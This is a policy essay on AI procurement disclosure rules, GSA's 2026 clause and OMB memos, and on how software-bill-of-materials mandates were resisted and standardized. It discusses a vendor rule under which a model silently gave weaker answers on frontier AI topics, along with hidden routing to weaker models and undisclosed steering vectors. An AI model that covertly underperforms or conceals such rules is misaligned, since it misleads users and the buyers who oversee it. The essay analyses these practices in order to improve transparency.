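Industry objected to much of this, and GSA's revised draft in June was narrower. It applied only when a language model processed government data, with exceptions for models built into common commercial products and for incidental uses. Crowell & Moring reported that contractors would no longer have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA also replaced the license that came with the ban on refusals. The new license covered only the commercially available features needed for the contract, which would ordinarily include the vendor's usual refusals.

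Vendors could easily use the trade-secret exemption to avoid disclosing behavioral policies. A company can often claim as a trade secret any information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it, and the wording of a classifier's rule or the threshold at which it triggers might well qualify. GSA still requested decision logic and operational parameters in June, but the exemption a few lines away would have given a vendor grounds to withhold a rule it wanted to keep secret.

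GSA also tried to reach the companies behind the seller. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain, even to firms that might not be parties to the main contract. Each of the four supply-chain roles had its own flow-down clause. In principle this was the right structure, because each firm would be asked for the information it had.

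In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, writing on behalf of companies that sell to the government, repeatedly said that AI developers would not answer contractors' questions. Under GSA's draft, contractors could show that they had checked their suppliers either by putting the clause's terms in their supplier contracts or by obtaining an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier had met the requirements. The coalition said neither option was practicable because the major model providers will not negotiate their standard terms and do not sign statements for individual customers.

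The coalition made the same complaint about almost every term that could expose a hidden policy. It wrote that a contractor that only builds on a model has no access to the model's decision logic or the developer's test methods, and often won't know the model has changed unless the developer publishes release notes. It also said that developers don't usually tell customers whether they configured a model to comply with foreign law. The coalition accepted that contractors could document their own work, including how they had set up their prompts, but wanted the duty limited to that.

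These companies had an interest in a lighter clause, but OMB had conceded the same point the previous December, and trade groups closer to the developers did not propose a solution. Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also told GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. It asked GSA to drop the duty to disclose changes made for foreign regulators, or to limit it to systems specially modified at a foreign government's request. With that limit, a vendor would not have to disclose a restriction built into its ordinary product to satisfy China or the European Union. That may be fair to a company that sells one product worldwide, but it would leave out the kind of political avoidance that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1.

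The coalition made a better suggestion at the end of one comment. GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it had accepted, from which contractors could choose. GSA would then be making the demand of the firms that write the models' rules, with the government's full buying power, which a small integrator lacks when it contracts with OpenAI.

Vendors also objected to the government's own secrecy. Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller software firms, objected that GSA could test a model by undisclosed methods, and that a contractor might learn the methods only when the government was already moving to end the contract. It acknowledged the government's reason for secrecy, that a company that knows the test can build a model to pass it, so it asked for a fixed, high-level description of the tests when the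 contract is signed. That seems a fair compromise. GSA could tell a vendor, for example, that it will test for commercial favoritism, but keep the questions secret.

The association also objected to the June draft's definition of a "material change", which included any modification that could affect the system's trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. Staff and automated tools may alter some of the many components in modern software many times a day. Any of these changes might affect performance, so a cautious contractor would have to report an enormous number of them. The objection is strong, because an agency that received hundreds of notices a week would be unlikely to spot the one announcing that its questions now went to a weaker model.

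### What survived in October

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and the final text shows their influence. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations after another round of public comment.

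The main disclosure terms survived in weaker form:

| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between models | Decisions and the reasons for them | Decisions, to the extent that the system records them |
| Notice of weakened guardrails or performance | Within seven days of identifying the change | Within seven days, if the change is itself material |
| Tests run by the government | Contractor must provide the tools | Contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
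| Political neutrality | No intentional partisan or ideological judgments | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

The routing term is the most relevant to hidden policies. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the contractor must summarize intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers, but that a new qualification limits this to functions the system performs and records. A vendor whose service keeps few records therefore has little to share. Agencies must be able to retrieve the summary, along with an audit trail for administrators, through a documented programming interface. If the required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor may develop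 it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute. Zava advises pulling one such summary during a trial and checking what is missing.

GSA also warned that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The log may show that a request went to a smaller model, but it won't show a preference that training put into the weights.

The seven-day notice has kept most of its content, including the duty to explain a change's purpose and its known drawbacks. Its main limitation is that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the damage, so the notice may arrive long after the change. A contractor that never measures performance after an update may never identify any damage. The double test of materiality ("material change that materially increases" bias, for instance) also makes it easier for a vendor to decide that a small rule need not be reported.

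The right to test was probably weakened the least. Under the final clause, the government can still run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users receive it. Will quotes wording that allows tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. The final text is tougher than the June draft in one respect, because the government can now suspend a model at any time. The draft let it suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with the model's performance problems.

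The neutrality rule had the most critics and was cut back the most. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still supply, on request, documentation and test methods tied to the principles, although the clause no longer lists the principles themselves. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the remaining language left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than before.

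His worry applies to disclosure more generally. An agency that has the right to see a vendor's system prompt can more easily demand changes to it, and a vendor might reasonably fear that a neutral request for information will lead to orders about content. That is a good reason to separate the power to see the prompt from the power to change it. A contract could require the vendor to disclose every rule of a certain kind, whatever the rule's politics, and leave the agency free to buy elsewhere if it dislikes what it finds.

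The change to flow-down may do the most harm to a buyer looking for hidden rules. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA dropped its definitions of the four supply-chain roles and now defines a subcontractor as a firm that, among other things, processes, transmits or handles government data. This makes sense for a clause meant mainly to protect that data. But if a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own machines for an agency, the developer never touches the agency's data. The clause would then apparently not cover the developer, even though only the developer knows what it trained the model to do. A developer that serves the model from its own computers handles the data and remains covered.

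Contractors may still rely on attestations from their subcontractors, and must make best efforts to vet them. GSA also accepted several smaller requests from the sellers. It capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. The June draft had required contractors to report any known noncompliance within 72 hours, but the final version requires this only for material violations. It is unclear from Will's report and Zava's commentary whether the clause kept the trade-secret exemption and the request for decision logic, the two provisions that would matter most to a vendor with something to hide.

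### Whether any of these terms would have exposed the Fable 5 rule

Anthropic originally had a rule for Claude Fable 5 under which it silently weakened answers about frontier AI development. This rule is a good test of these texts, because a disclosure requirement that misses a rule like this will miss many others. Anthropic knew about the rule and could describe it in a paragraph. The rule was unrelated to party politics and affected very few requests.

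Only M-26-04 was in force when Anthropic released the model on June 9. An agency that issued a solicitation that day had to request a system card and would have learned of the rule from it, but only because Anthropic had chosen to disclose the rule there. According to Vought, these cards often include summaries of training, known risks and test scores. Anthropic could have written a card that fit this description without mentioning the rule.

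The optional tier comes a little closer. An agency could have asked what type of outputs Anthropic's safety filters restricted, and a truthful answer would have included frontier AI development. But Anthropic could also have argued that it restricted no outputs, since Fable 5 still answered these requests, though less well. If the agency had then asked directly about weakened answers, it would have had to connect the question to one of the two principles. Truth-seeking fits better, because an answer that a vendor has deliberately made worse falls short of truthfulness. That argument is reasonable, but an agency should not have to win it to find out how its software works.

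Had it been in force, GSA's March draft would have come closest to requiring disclosure. Fable 5 uses reasoning, so the duty to summarize intermediate steps would have applied, and a classifier that flags a request and triggers a weaker answer looks very much like a "decision point". On that reading, Anthropic would have had to record each intervention and show it to the government. But Anthropic could have replied that the draft covered the steps of reasoning and retrieval, not the safeguards around them. The routing provision would not have applied, because Fable 5 did not fall back to another model under this rule. Nor would the ban on refusals, because the model did not refuse.

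The notice requirement works better for a rule introduced during a contract than for one present at launch. If an agency had been using Fable 5 for months and Anthropic had then added the rule, Anthropic would have deliberately degraded performance and could hardly have claimed not to have identified the change. It would have been harder to settle whether the change was material, because the clause does not specify whether a contractor should judge materiality across all its customers or for the agency that holds the contract. The outcome would depend on that choice, since a benefits office would never have encountered the rule, while a government laboratory that trains language models might have encountered it every day.

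The government's right to test would not have forced the vendor to disclose anything either. A benchmark with many questions about training large models might have shown that Fable 5 did surprisingly badly on them, but the agency would not have known why, since a model can be weak at something for ordinary reasons.

None of these texts would have compelled Anthropic to state the rule plainly, although a determined contracting officer might have used the March draft to get that disclosure. They are better at covering policies that switch models. The final clause would apply to OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations, or to the visible fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, if the system recorded the switch. This gives vendors an awkward incentive to weaken the original model's answer with a steering vector, which they may not have to disclose, rather than send a flagged request to a weaker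 model, which they must reveal in the log. The user is worse informed when the vendor uses the steering vector.

### Europe and private buyers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses that build products on them. The documentation must allow those businesses to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must include the acceptable use policy, the technical requirements for integration, and information about the training data. This addresses part of the problem American contractors complained about, because integrators have a legal right to the information and do not have to negotiate for it. A deliberately weakened skill could reasonably count as a limitation. But the Act's list of required contents does not include conditional rules, and the Act protects trade secrets. Developers also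 owe the documentation to integrators, so a ministry that buys a finished chatbot does not benefit directly.

The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them instructions describing how the systems perform and where they fail, but this duty does not yet apply. In the meantime, public bodies can use model contract clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version for high-risk systems and the lighter version for others are both voluntary, so they bind a supplier only if the buyer puts them in the contract and the supplier signs it. Both include terms on documentation and on helping the buyer explain the system's decisions. If a citizen challenged a decision, the supplier's help in explaining it could reveal a hidden rule, provided that the supplier traced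 the decision back to that rule. The buyer would still have to know which decision to ask about.

Private companies mostly accept what vendors offer everyone. If the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement is right that the large providers do not negotiate their terms with government contractors, an ordinary business is unlikely to do better. It receives the published system card and whatever notices the vendor chooses to issue. According to Zava, Anthropic announced on September 30 that it would retire one of its Sonnet models on November 30, which gave developers 61 days to move. Such notices are useful for planning a switch, but customers still have to find out for themselves whether the replacement behaves differently.

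Zava suggests that private buyers copy parts of GSA's clause when they renew a contract, but not assume they have GSA's bargaining power. One term worth copying is a period when the customer can use both the old and new models to compare them. GSA's clause sets this period at 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, though the contractor need only make reasonable efforts to provide it. If an outside developer controls the old model's retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to obtain access to the successor.

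Another term worth copying is the right to run tests on the live service. Zava recommends doing this during the pilot, because tests on a separate demonstration copy would not show the buyer the behavior of the service its staff will use. Such tests don't depend on the vendor disclosing anything, and a customer with a good set of questions can repeat them after every update. But testing requires money and skill, and a small firm that lacks both has only the system card to rely on.

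## How SBOM requirements were written, resisted and standardized

A buyer that cannot run its own tests depends on what the vendor discloses. Since 2018, governments have been trying to get software vendors to list the components in each product in a software bill of materials (SBOM), and their experience is a good guide to what a purchasing mandate can achieve. Eighteen agencies in 14 countries now share a definition of the SBOM. But the US government never required most of its suppliers to provide one, and in January 2026 it dropped the weaker requirement it had imposed instead.

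### From a public meeting to an executive order

The effort began in July 2018, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, held an open meeting on how to let users see the components in their software. NTIA had no power to give software vendors orders. The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) describes four working groups that came out of the meeting. One worked out what an SBOM should look like, another collected uses for it, a third compared existing formats, and the fourth ran a trial with medical device makers and hospitals that used their devices. Volunteers led the groups, which met every week or two. The participants drafted the documents, and NTIA acted as a neutral host.

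The idea became politically viable after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies in 2020 through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software. On May 12, 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, "Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity" (Federal Register, 2021). The order gave Commerce 60 days to publish minimum elements for an SBOM. Federal guidance on secure software would then cover giving purchasers an SBOM for each product, directly or on a public website, and OMB would require agencies to follow that guidance. Within a year, the Department of Homeland Security was to recommend contract language to the council that writes federal purchasing regulations. If the council amended the regulations, agencies were to remove noncompliant products from their standing contracts.

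That final step would have cost vendors real business, but several agencies had to act first. Commerce finished its part in two months. The steps that would have bound vendors went much more slowly.

An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The Commerce Department acknowledged in its report that several recent high-profile attacks had targeted the tools and systems used to build software, not the components that an SBOM lists.

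### What Commerce asked for in 2021

Commerce could work fast because the volunteers had already spent three years on the subject. It gave the public 15 days to comment, received about 88 responses, and interviewed 32 federal officials.

The minimum elements fell into three groups: data fields, support for automation, and practices. The seven data fields are meant to identify each component well enough for a computer to look it up elsewhere. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program contains Log4j, a free library that programs use to keep logs, in which researchers found a severe flaw in late 2021. The SBOM entry would give the library's supplier, name, version and any other identifier that databases use for it, and would record that the scheduling program includes it. The last two fields give the entry's author, who may not be the software's maker, and the time when the author assembled the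 data. With the library's name and version, the hospital could check within minutes whether its copy was affected.

Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of programs, so Commerce required machine-readable formats. It accepted three, SPDX, CycloneDX and software identification (SWID) tags, and excluded proprietary ones. Some commenters wanted a single format. Commerce declined, reasoning that all three were in use, that the government might be a poor judge of which should win, and that computers are good at converting between them.

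The practices dealt with how vendors and customers should handle the list. A vendor had to produce a new SBOM for each build or release, listing at least the top-level components in enough detail for someone to trace the components inside them. Commerce also told authors to mark "known unknowns", the places where the list was incomplete. If nothing is listed beneath a component, it may have no further parts, or the author may never have looked. Under the 2021 rule, readers should assume that the data is incomplete unless the author states that it is complete.

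This default is the part of the SBOM design most worth copying for hidden behavioral policies. If a vendor left the line about competitors blank, that would mean the vendor hadn't answered, not that competitors get the same treatment as everyone else.

The Commerce Department asked customers to tolerate occasional errors and accept good-faith corrections without penalizing the vendor, since few companies had much experience with SBOMs. It did not extend that tolerance to "intentional obfuscation or willful ignorance". Willful ignorance is hard to prove, because a vendor that prefers not to investigate its own product will seldom record that decision.

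Commerce was much less demanding with online services. It recommended that, for the time being, cloud providers simply assert that they kept an SBOM internally and could act on it. Most customers use AI models through such services, so the first SBOM standard was weakest for the products most like a commercial chatbot.

### Four arguments against a requirement

Industry groups objected at every stage. The Information Technology Industry Council sent the Commerce Department a long critique on June 17, 2021. Other groups joined in 2022 because both chambers of Congress were considering SBOM provisions for the annual defense bill. Section 6722 of the House version would have required companies selling to the Department of Homeland Security to provide a bill of materials and certify that the listed items were free of known vulnerabilities or defects. Section 1627 of the Senate version would have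 required the Department of Defense to set its own SBOM requirements.

The groups mainly argued that SBOMs were not ready. ITI (2021) wrote that few companies yet used them and that the government should seek consensus before imposing a requirement. Four groups repeated the point in a letter to congressional committee leaders on September 14, 2022. FCW's *Industry cautions on software security regs in the defense bill* quoted their view that SBOMs would not be useful enough to agencies "because of a lack of standardization". Ross Nodurft, who directed one of the groups, said that SBOMs could be useful but were not mature enough to write into law.

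The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and four other associations offered better evidence in a second letter that November. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts created by Biden's order, had studied the Log4j episode and found that SBOMs described the same fields in different ways and often lacked version information, which made them hard for recipients to process automatically. If an entry named Log4j without its version, a hospital would not know from that entry whether its software was vulnerable.

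Supporters replied that the industry was exaggerating. Energy Central's open *Letter to Congress Please Don’t Hamstring your Cybersecurity Staff* called the claim that SBOMs were premature "misinformation". It pointed out that people had been working on standards and tools for more than four years, that two established formats existed, and that Microsoft had released free software for making and reading SBOMs.

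Both sides were partly right. The formats existed, but the board was describing how companies filled them in. Waiting gives vendors little reason to improve a document that no customer asks for. ITI had also weakened its own case in 2021 by describing an SBOM for internal use as an industry best practice. If good vendors already kept such a list, the dispute was mostly about sharing it.

The Chamber also argued for delay by quoting the Commerce report's warning that organizations would face significant costs if they had to handle many incompatible kinds of SBOM. Commerce had given that warning to explain why the government needed common rules.

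The groups also made a strong case against duplicated rules. ITI listed existing federal security standards that already covered component inventories and asked the government not to add a parallel demand. The risk was more concrete by late 2022, when the House and Senate were writing separate requirements for two departments. A company selling the same program to both might have had to prepare two different documents. The Chamber preferred to leave the matter to OMB, which could set one policy for all agencies.

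Confidentiality was a third concern. ITI argued that public SBOMs could reveal how many critical systems relied on the same piece of code, which would interest attackers and competitors. It also regarded a company's choice of open-source components as proprietary, because someone might use the list to reverse engineer the product. It added that some vendors had contracts that barred them from naming licensed components.

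Commerce responded by letting vendors restrict who saw an SBOM, provided they spelled out the terms and allowed customers to load the data into their own security tools. This is a better compromise than the trade-secret exemption in GSA's June 2026 draft for AI contracts, because the customer still receives the list even if the vendor keeps it from the public and its rivals. The wording of a classifier's rule may be more sensitive than a list of libraries, since a user who knows where the boundary lies can word requests to avoid it. That is a reason to limit which officials read the wording, and perhaps to leave out the exact threshold, but not to hide the rule's existence from the buyer.

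Finally, the groups doubted that customers could do anything useful with the data. A flaw in a component does not always endanger the product that contains it, because the product may never run the faulty part. ITI feared that customers would waste time on harmless flaws and neglect dangerous ones. Commerce largely agreed, citing vendor data suggesting that only a small share of vulnerable components had a security impact where customers used them. Its remedy was a companion document called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, or VEX, in which a supplier can state that a flaw does not affect its product. This helps, but the customer then has to trust the supplier's judgment about its own software.

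ITI's more basic complaint was that some online services change daily or even more often, so an SBOM could be obsolete almost as soon as the vendor sent it, and customers could not install a fix themselves anyway. The Chamber similarly objected to the popular comparison with food labels, because the ingredients of packaged food stay the same after it leaves the factory, while software keeps changing. Both objections are stronger for behavioral policies, since a vendor can change a prompt much faster than it can replace a library throughout a large product.

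ITI also made its case to OMB, which the other groups had told Congress should make the decision. In a letter that SecurityWeek quoted, ITI called SBOMs "premature and of limited utility" and asked OMB to discourage agencies from requiring them until agencies were ready to use them. A commentator at Energy Central replied that any vendor with sound development practices could easily make a minimal SBOM, and that agencies had ample tools for processing one. The passages that circulated from the letter and the reply gave no figures on how many agencies could process SBOMs.

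### How Congress settled it

FedScoop's *Software supply chain amendment omitted from NDAA text* reported in December 2022 that negotiators had left the House provision, section 6722, out of the final defense bill after industry had called it "vague" and "internally inconsistent". According to Nextgov's *Key Cyber and Tech Provisions Included—and Excluded—from the Final NDAA* (2022), analysts had correctly predicted that industry opposition would defeat provisions giving the government a clearer view of its vendors' supply chains.

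It is hard to know how much the letters mattered, because negotiators drop many provisions from defense bills every year. But section 6722 was easy to criticize. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that, beyond the SBOM, it required vendors to certify that their products had no known security flaws. Nearly all large programs contain some known flaws, most of them minor, so an honest vendor could rarely have signed. The section also called for plans to fix any vulnerabilities that vendors identified, which makes little sense if the vendor has just certified that there are none. When the section was dropped, the SBOM requirement went with it, although vendors could feasibly have met that part.

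Buyers of AI could easily repeat this mistake. A vendor can list the conditional rules it wrote, but after OpenAI's experience with goblins, no vendor could honestly certify that its model has no other conditional behavior. Only the least careful vendors would sign a clause demanding that certificate, and the clause would give trade groups a good reason to oppose the whole disclosure requirement.

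### The federal rule, from attestation to repeal

OMB carried out the executive order in a milder form. On the day the four groups wrote to Congress, OMB director Shalanda Young issued *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). The memo, known as M-22-18, required agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following the government's secure development practices. Agencies could insist on an outside assessment for critical products, but the vendor's own attestation was normally enough.

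OMB adopted the standard that the volunteers wrote but left SBOMs optional. An agency could require one if the software was critical enough or if the agency otherwise decided it needed one. An agency that required one had to request it in a format Commerce had accepted, and consider whether an SBOM that another agency already held would do.

A vendor that could not attest to every practice could instead name the practices it did not follow, explain how it dealt with the resulting risks, and submit a plan for adopting those practices. If the agency was satisfied, it could use the software anyway. An admitted gap therefore started a negotiation, much as "known unknowns" do in an SBOM. OMB also barred both sides from publishing these admissions, so a vendor could be candid with an agency without exposing its weaknesses to attackers.

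The first deadline, for critical software, was originally June 11, 2023. Two days before that date, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) postponed it until three months after OMB approved a standard attestation form, and set the deadline for all other covered software at six months after approval. OMB did not approve the form until March 2024, a year and a half after the original memo.

Young's 2023 memo, M-23-16, also narrowed the rule. Agencies did not have to collect attestations from the makers of components inside a product, because OMB considered the producer of the finished product best placed to ensure its security. ITI had argued in 2021 that SBOMs, too, should come from the supplier of the final product. Relying on the final supplier makes sense for ordinary software, because a company that builds a library into its product can normally test it and often read its code. It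 works badly for AI because, as contractors later told GSA, the final seller often doesn't know what rules the developer built in.

OMB made another exception for proprietary software that anyone can obtain for free, such as web browsers. It reasoned that agencies could not realistically get an attestation because users of such software cannot negotiate with the producer. The exception is reasonable, but it shows how much a purchasing rule depends on there being a sale. If an official uses the free version of a chatbot, the agency has no payment to withhold.

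On January 23, 2026, OMB ended the common requirement that agencies collect attestations. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded both earlier memos and called their accounting processes "unproven and burdensome". He argued that the policy had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks. The new memo, M-26-05, is two pages long and contains no estimate of the burden. It leaves SBOM policy largely unchanged. Agencies may include a contract term that requires a current SBOM on request, and they may keep using the old attestation form.

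Vought was more precise than his predecessor about cloud platforms. He said an agency that adopts an SBOM term should require the vendor to provide an SBOM for the "runtime production environment", meaning the software that is running when customers use the service. Otherwise, a vendor might supply a list for a release it had since modified. An agency asking about behavioral policies would need the same wording.

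SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, regretted the repeal. It wrote that it had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". A vendor with a mature security program would already meet the standard, and only had to state that it followed the selected practices, not document its process. SAFECode's main reservation was that the government had selected too few practices. The group had liked having a single set of expectations for the whole government. It now feared that each agency would set its own, and that vendors would spend time on custom paperwork instead of security.

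This weakens Vought's complaint about the burden, although smaller vendors without a mature program may well have found the process harder. It also suggests a limit to what the attestations achieved. They were easy to sign partly because they contained so little information about any particular product.

In 2022 the Chamber had warned Congress against separate rules for separate departments. The law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) described the repeal as a move from uniform requirements to a decentralized approach in which each agency sets its own, and said the practical effect was still to be seen. The repeal could therefore create the patchwork the industry had feared.

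The requirement rested on a memo, so one OMB director could undo another's work with a two-page document. Biden's order had envisioned a change to the purchasing regulations, which would have been harder to reverse, but M-22-18 recorded only that the regulators planned to propose such a change.

### Mandates that rest on law

In the same month that Congress left section 6722 out of the defense bill, it passed an SBOM requirement for medical devices as part of a spending act that Biden signed on December 29, 2022. The requirement applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 29, 2023, companies applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market such a device have had to include an SBOM covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The FDA made allowances at first, but from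 October 1, 2023, it was prepared to refuse applications that left out the required material.

The penalty makes the rule much stronger than anything OMB tried. A software company that disliked the attestation form could still sell to private customers, but a device maker that does not satisfy the FDA cannot legally sell the device in the United States. Congress may also have found the device rule easier to accept because NTIA's trial had involved device makers and hospitals from the start, which made it harder to claim that nobody was ready. A hospital has an obvious interest in knowing whether an infusion pump contains a vulnerable software library.

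Europe went further and covered most connected products. CISA and its partners note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level components. The Act came into force in December 2024, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Under the text as adopted, most of the other duties, including the SBOM, apply from December 11, 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the Act's essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

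Neither law gives buyers a right to the SBOM, as a contract clause would. The device maker must give its SBOM to the FDA, although FDA guidance encourages companies to share it with users too. Under the European Act, the manufacturer keeps the SBOM in its files and must show it to authorities on request, but can decide whether to share it with customers. A ministry that wanted the SBOM would still have to require it by contract. The legal duty would make that requirement easier to meet, since the vendor would already have the document.

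A law on hidden behavioral policies could work the same way. The legislature would make vendors write their rules down, and large buyers would ask for copies. In the United States, such a law would probably face the same constitutional challenge that xAI has brought against California's requirement to publish training-data summaries. Requiring vendors to file their rules confidentially with a regulator might be easier to defend than requiring them to publish the rules.

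### The 2026 minimum elements

Work on the standard continued while the federal mandate weakened. CISA, which had taken over the work from NTIA, published a draft update in August 2025. It released the final version with its partner agencies on July 29, 2026. The agencies state that the update creates no new requirements and refines how organizations should produce and request SBOMs.

It has 17 data fields, ten more than in 2021. Three of the new fields help a recipient identify and check a component. They give its license, its hash value, and the method used to calculate the hash. The hash is a short string calculated from the component's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so a recipient can repeat the calculation to check for changes. The other seven fields describe the SBOM itself: its author's digital signature, its version, the name and version of its format, the name and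 version of the tool that produced it, and the stage of development at which the author generated it. The stage matters because a list made from source code can differ from one made by examining the finished program.

The agencies also revised some of the old elements. "Supplier name" became "component producer", because people had disagreed about whether a distributor counted as a supplier. The minimum now covers every component in the product, at any depth, rather than only the top-level ones. The agencies dropped SWID tags from the accepted formats because few people used them for SBOMs. They also withdrew the special tolerance for mistakes because they thought better tools now allow customers to expect accurate data, though researchers have found plenty of errors in real SBOMs. Customers should still accept corrections, but may consider errors when judging a supplier's risk.

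The "known unknowns" requirement also became stricter. Companies had complained that the term was ambiguous, so the agencies now separate unknown entries from withheld ones. SBOM authors should also give recipients a way to ask about redacted information relevant to security, and a customer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

Comparing ITI's requests of 2021 with the two versions shows how far the industry's objections held up:

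| ITI's position in 2021 | 2021 elements | 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the relationships between components | Included | Included |
| Make the component's hash optional | Recommended only | Minimum field |
| List only direct inclusions | Top-level components at least | All components |
| Limit access to those who need it | Vendor may limit access on stated terms | Vendor may limit access, but authorized parties must be able to share |
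| Consider a digital signature for the whole SBOM | Encouraged | Minimum field |

On most points, ITI won at most a delay. Commerce started with requirements most vendors could meet, and its successors raised the minimum once the tools had improved. If Commerce had required hashes and complete dependency depth in 2021, it would have been much harder to answer the complaint that SBOMs were premature.

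### Why a standard was possible

Much of the credit belongs to the way programmers already worked. Build software needs a list of which components and versions to fetch, so a tool can produce most of an SBOM automatically. Well-run companies also had reason to keep such a record before the government asked vendors to tidy it up and share it. Commerce named tracking open-source licenses as an early use, and ITI recognized the value of an internal SBOM for responding to security flaws.

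It also helped that the facts in an SBOM are fairly neutral. People who disagree about other things can still agree that a program contains version 2.14 of a library. Customers can then check public databases of known flaws to see whether that version is dangerous. Matching names is still difficult because no single naming system covers all software, companies merge, and projects split. But the agencies could work on that problem gradually while customers used the entries that did match.

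The purchasing mandate's contribution is less certain. Executive Order 14028 gave the volunteers' work a deadline and official status, and OMB's optional term specified which formats vendors should prepare. But the Log4j flaw, the device law and the European Act also added pressure for SBOMs, and NTIA had begun its work three years before the order. The federal government probably contributed most by settling early on a common definition that later laws and contracts could refer to.

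Behavioral policies have only some of these advantages. Engineers already keep system prompts and router settings in versioned files, so a vendor could export a record of them with every release. Training produces no comparable file listing the preferences it put into the weights. No public database lists harmful rules either, so an agency that learned that questions about one supplier went to a weaker model would need staff with the time and knowledge to work out whether that mattered.

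## How accurate SBOMs are and whether buyers use them

An SBOM should be easier to get right than a list of behavioral policies, because software components are files that people can inspect. In practice, tools generate most SBOMs automatically, and they often disagree about the same program. In *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java*, published in IEEE Security & Privacy, Balliu, Baudry and colleagues (2023) ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects, the largest of which had 1.5 million lines of code. They compared each SBOM with the list of components recorded by Maven, the program that fetches each project's components and builds the software. An SBOM entry counted as correct only if both its name and its version matched Maven's record. Precision was the share of an SBOM's entries that were correct, and recall was the share of a project's components that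 the SBOM correctly listed.

The best tool, Build-Info-Go, averaged 94% precision and 87% recall. The CycloneDX Maven plugin averaged 92% and 66%, and OpenRewrite 96% and 39%. Nearly all of OpenRewrite's entries were correct, so a customer who spot-checked them would have been impressed, even though the lists left out about three fifths of the components. These averages exclude 37 of the 156 runs, in which the SBOM was empty or listed no components.

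Part of the gap comes from different definitions of which components count. By default, OpenRewrite omits components that developers use only for testing and don't ship to customers. Balliu and colleagues counted them because a malicious test component can tamper with software while it is being built. A hospital that only wants to know what is running on its servers might reasonably prefer the shorter list. Other errors were plain mistakes, such as when a tool called jbom got only two of one project's 109 components right, mostly because it recorded the wrong versions.

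A disclosure list can fail in four ways: the vendor never supplies it, it contains errors, the software changes after the vendor writes it, or the buyer never reads it. Researchers know the most about errors because they can run SBOM tools on public code, but they need a company's cooperation to learn whether anyone there reads the lists.

### Lists with errors

Larger studies have found even less agreement between tools. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python in October 2024, and repeated the experiment a year later with updated tools. They generated 55,444 SBOMs in all. When they compared the tools in pairs, agreement on which packages a project contained averaged between 8% and 13%, depending on the language. In the repeat, it was between 7% and 9%, not a statistically significant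 change.

Wang and colleagues also compiled hand-checked lists of the packages in 100 small Python projects to test the tools against. GitHub's tool did best, with 74% precision and 58.5% recall, but they could evaluate its SBOMs for only 36 of the projects. Syft, a popular open-source tool, found 12% of the packages, and ScanCode found none. Half of ScanCode's SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the other half contained only information about ScanCode.

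An SBOM like that can still pass a basic format check. All six tools filled in every field that the SBOM formats require, but those fields describe the document, not the software. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusion of completeness". *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) similarly objects to research that grades SBOMs by whether they contain the required fields, since this can't show whether all the relevant components are listed. A filled field may also be wrong. Microsoft's tool named a supplier for 62% of the packages it listed in Python projects, but its accuracy on suppliers in the hand-checked sample was below 10%.

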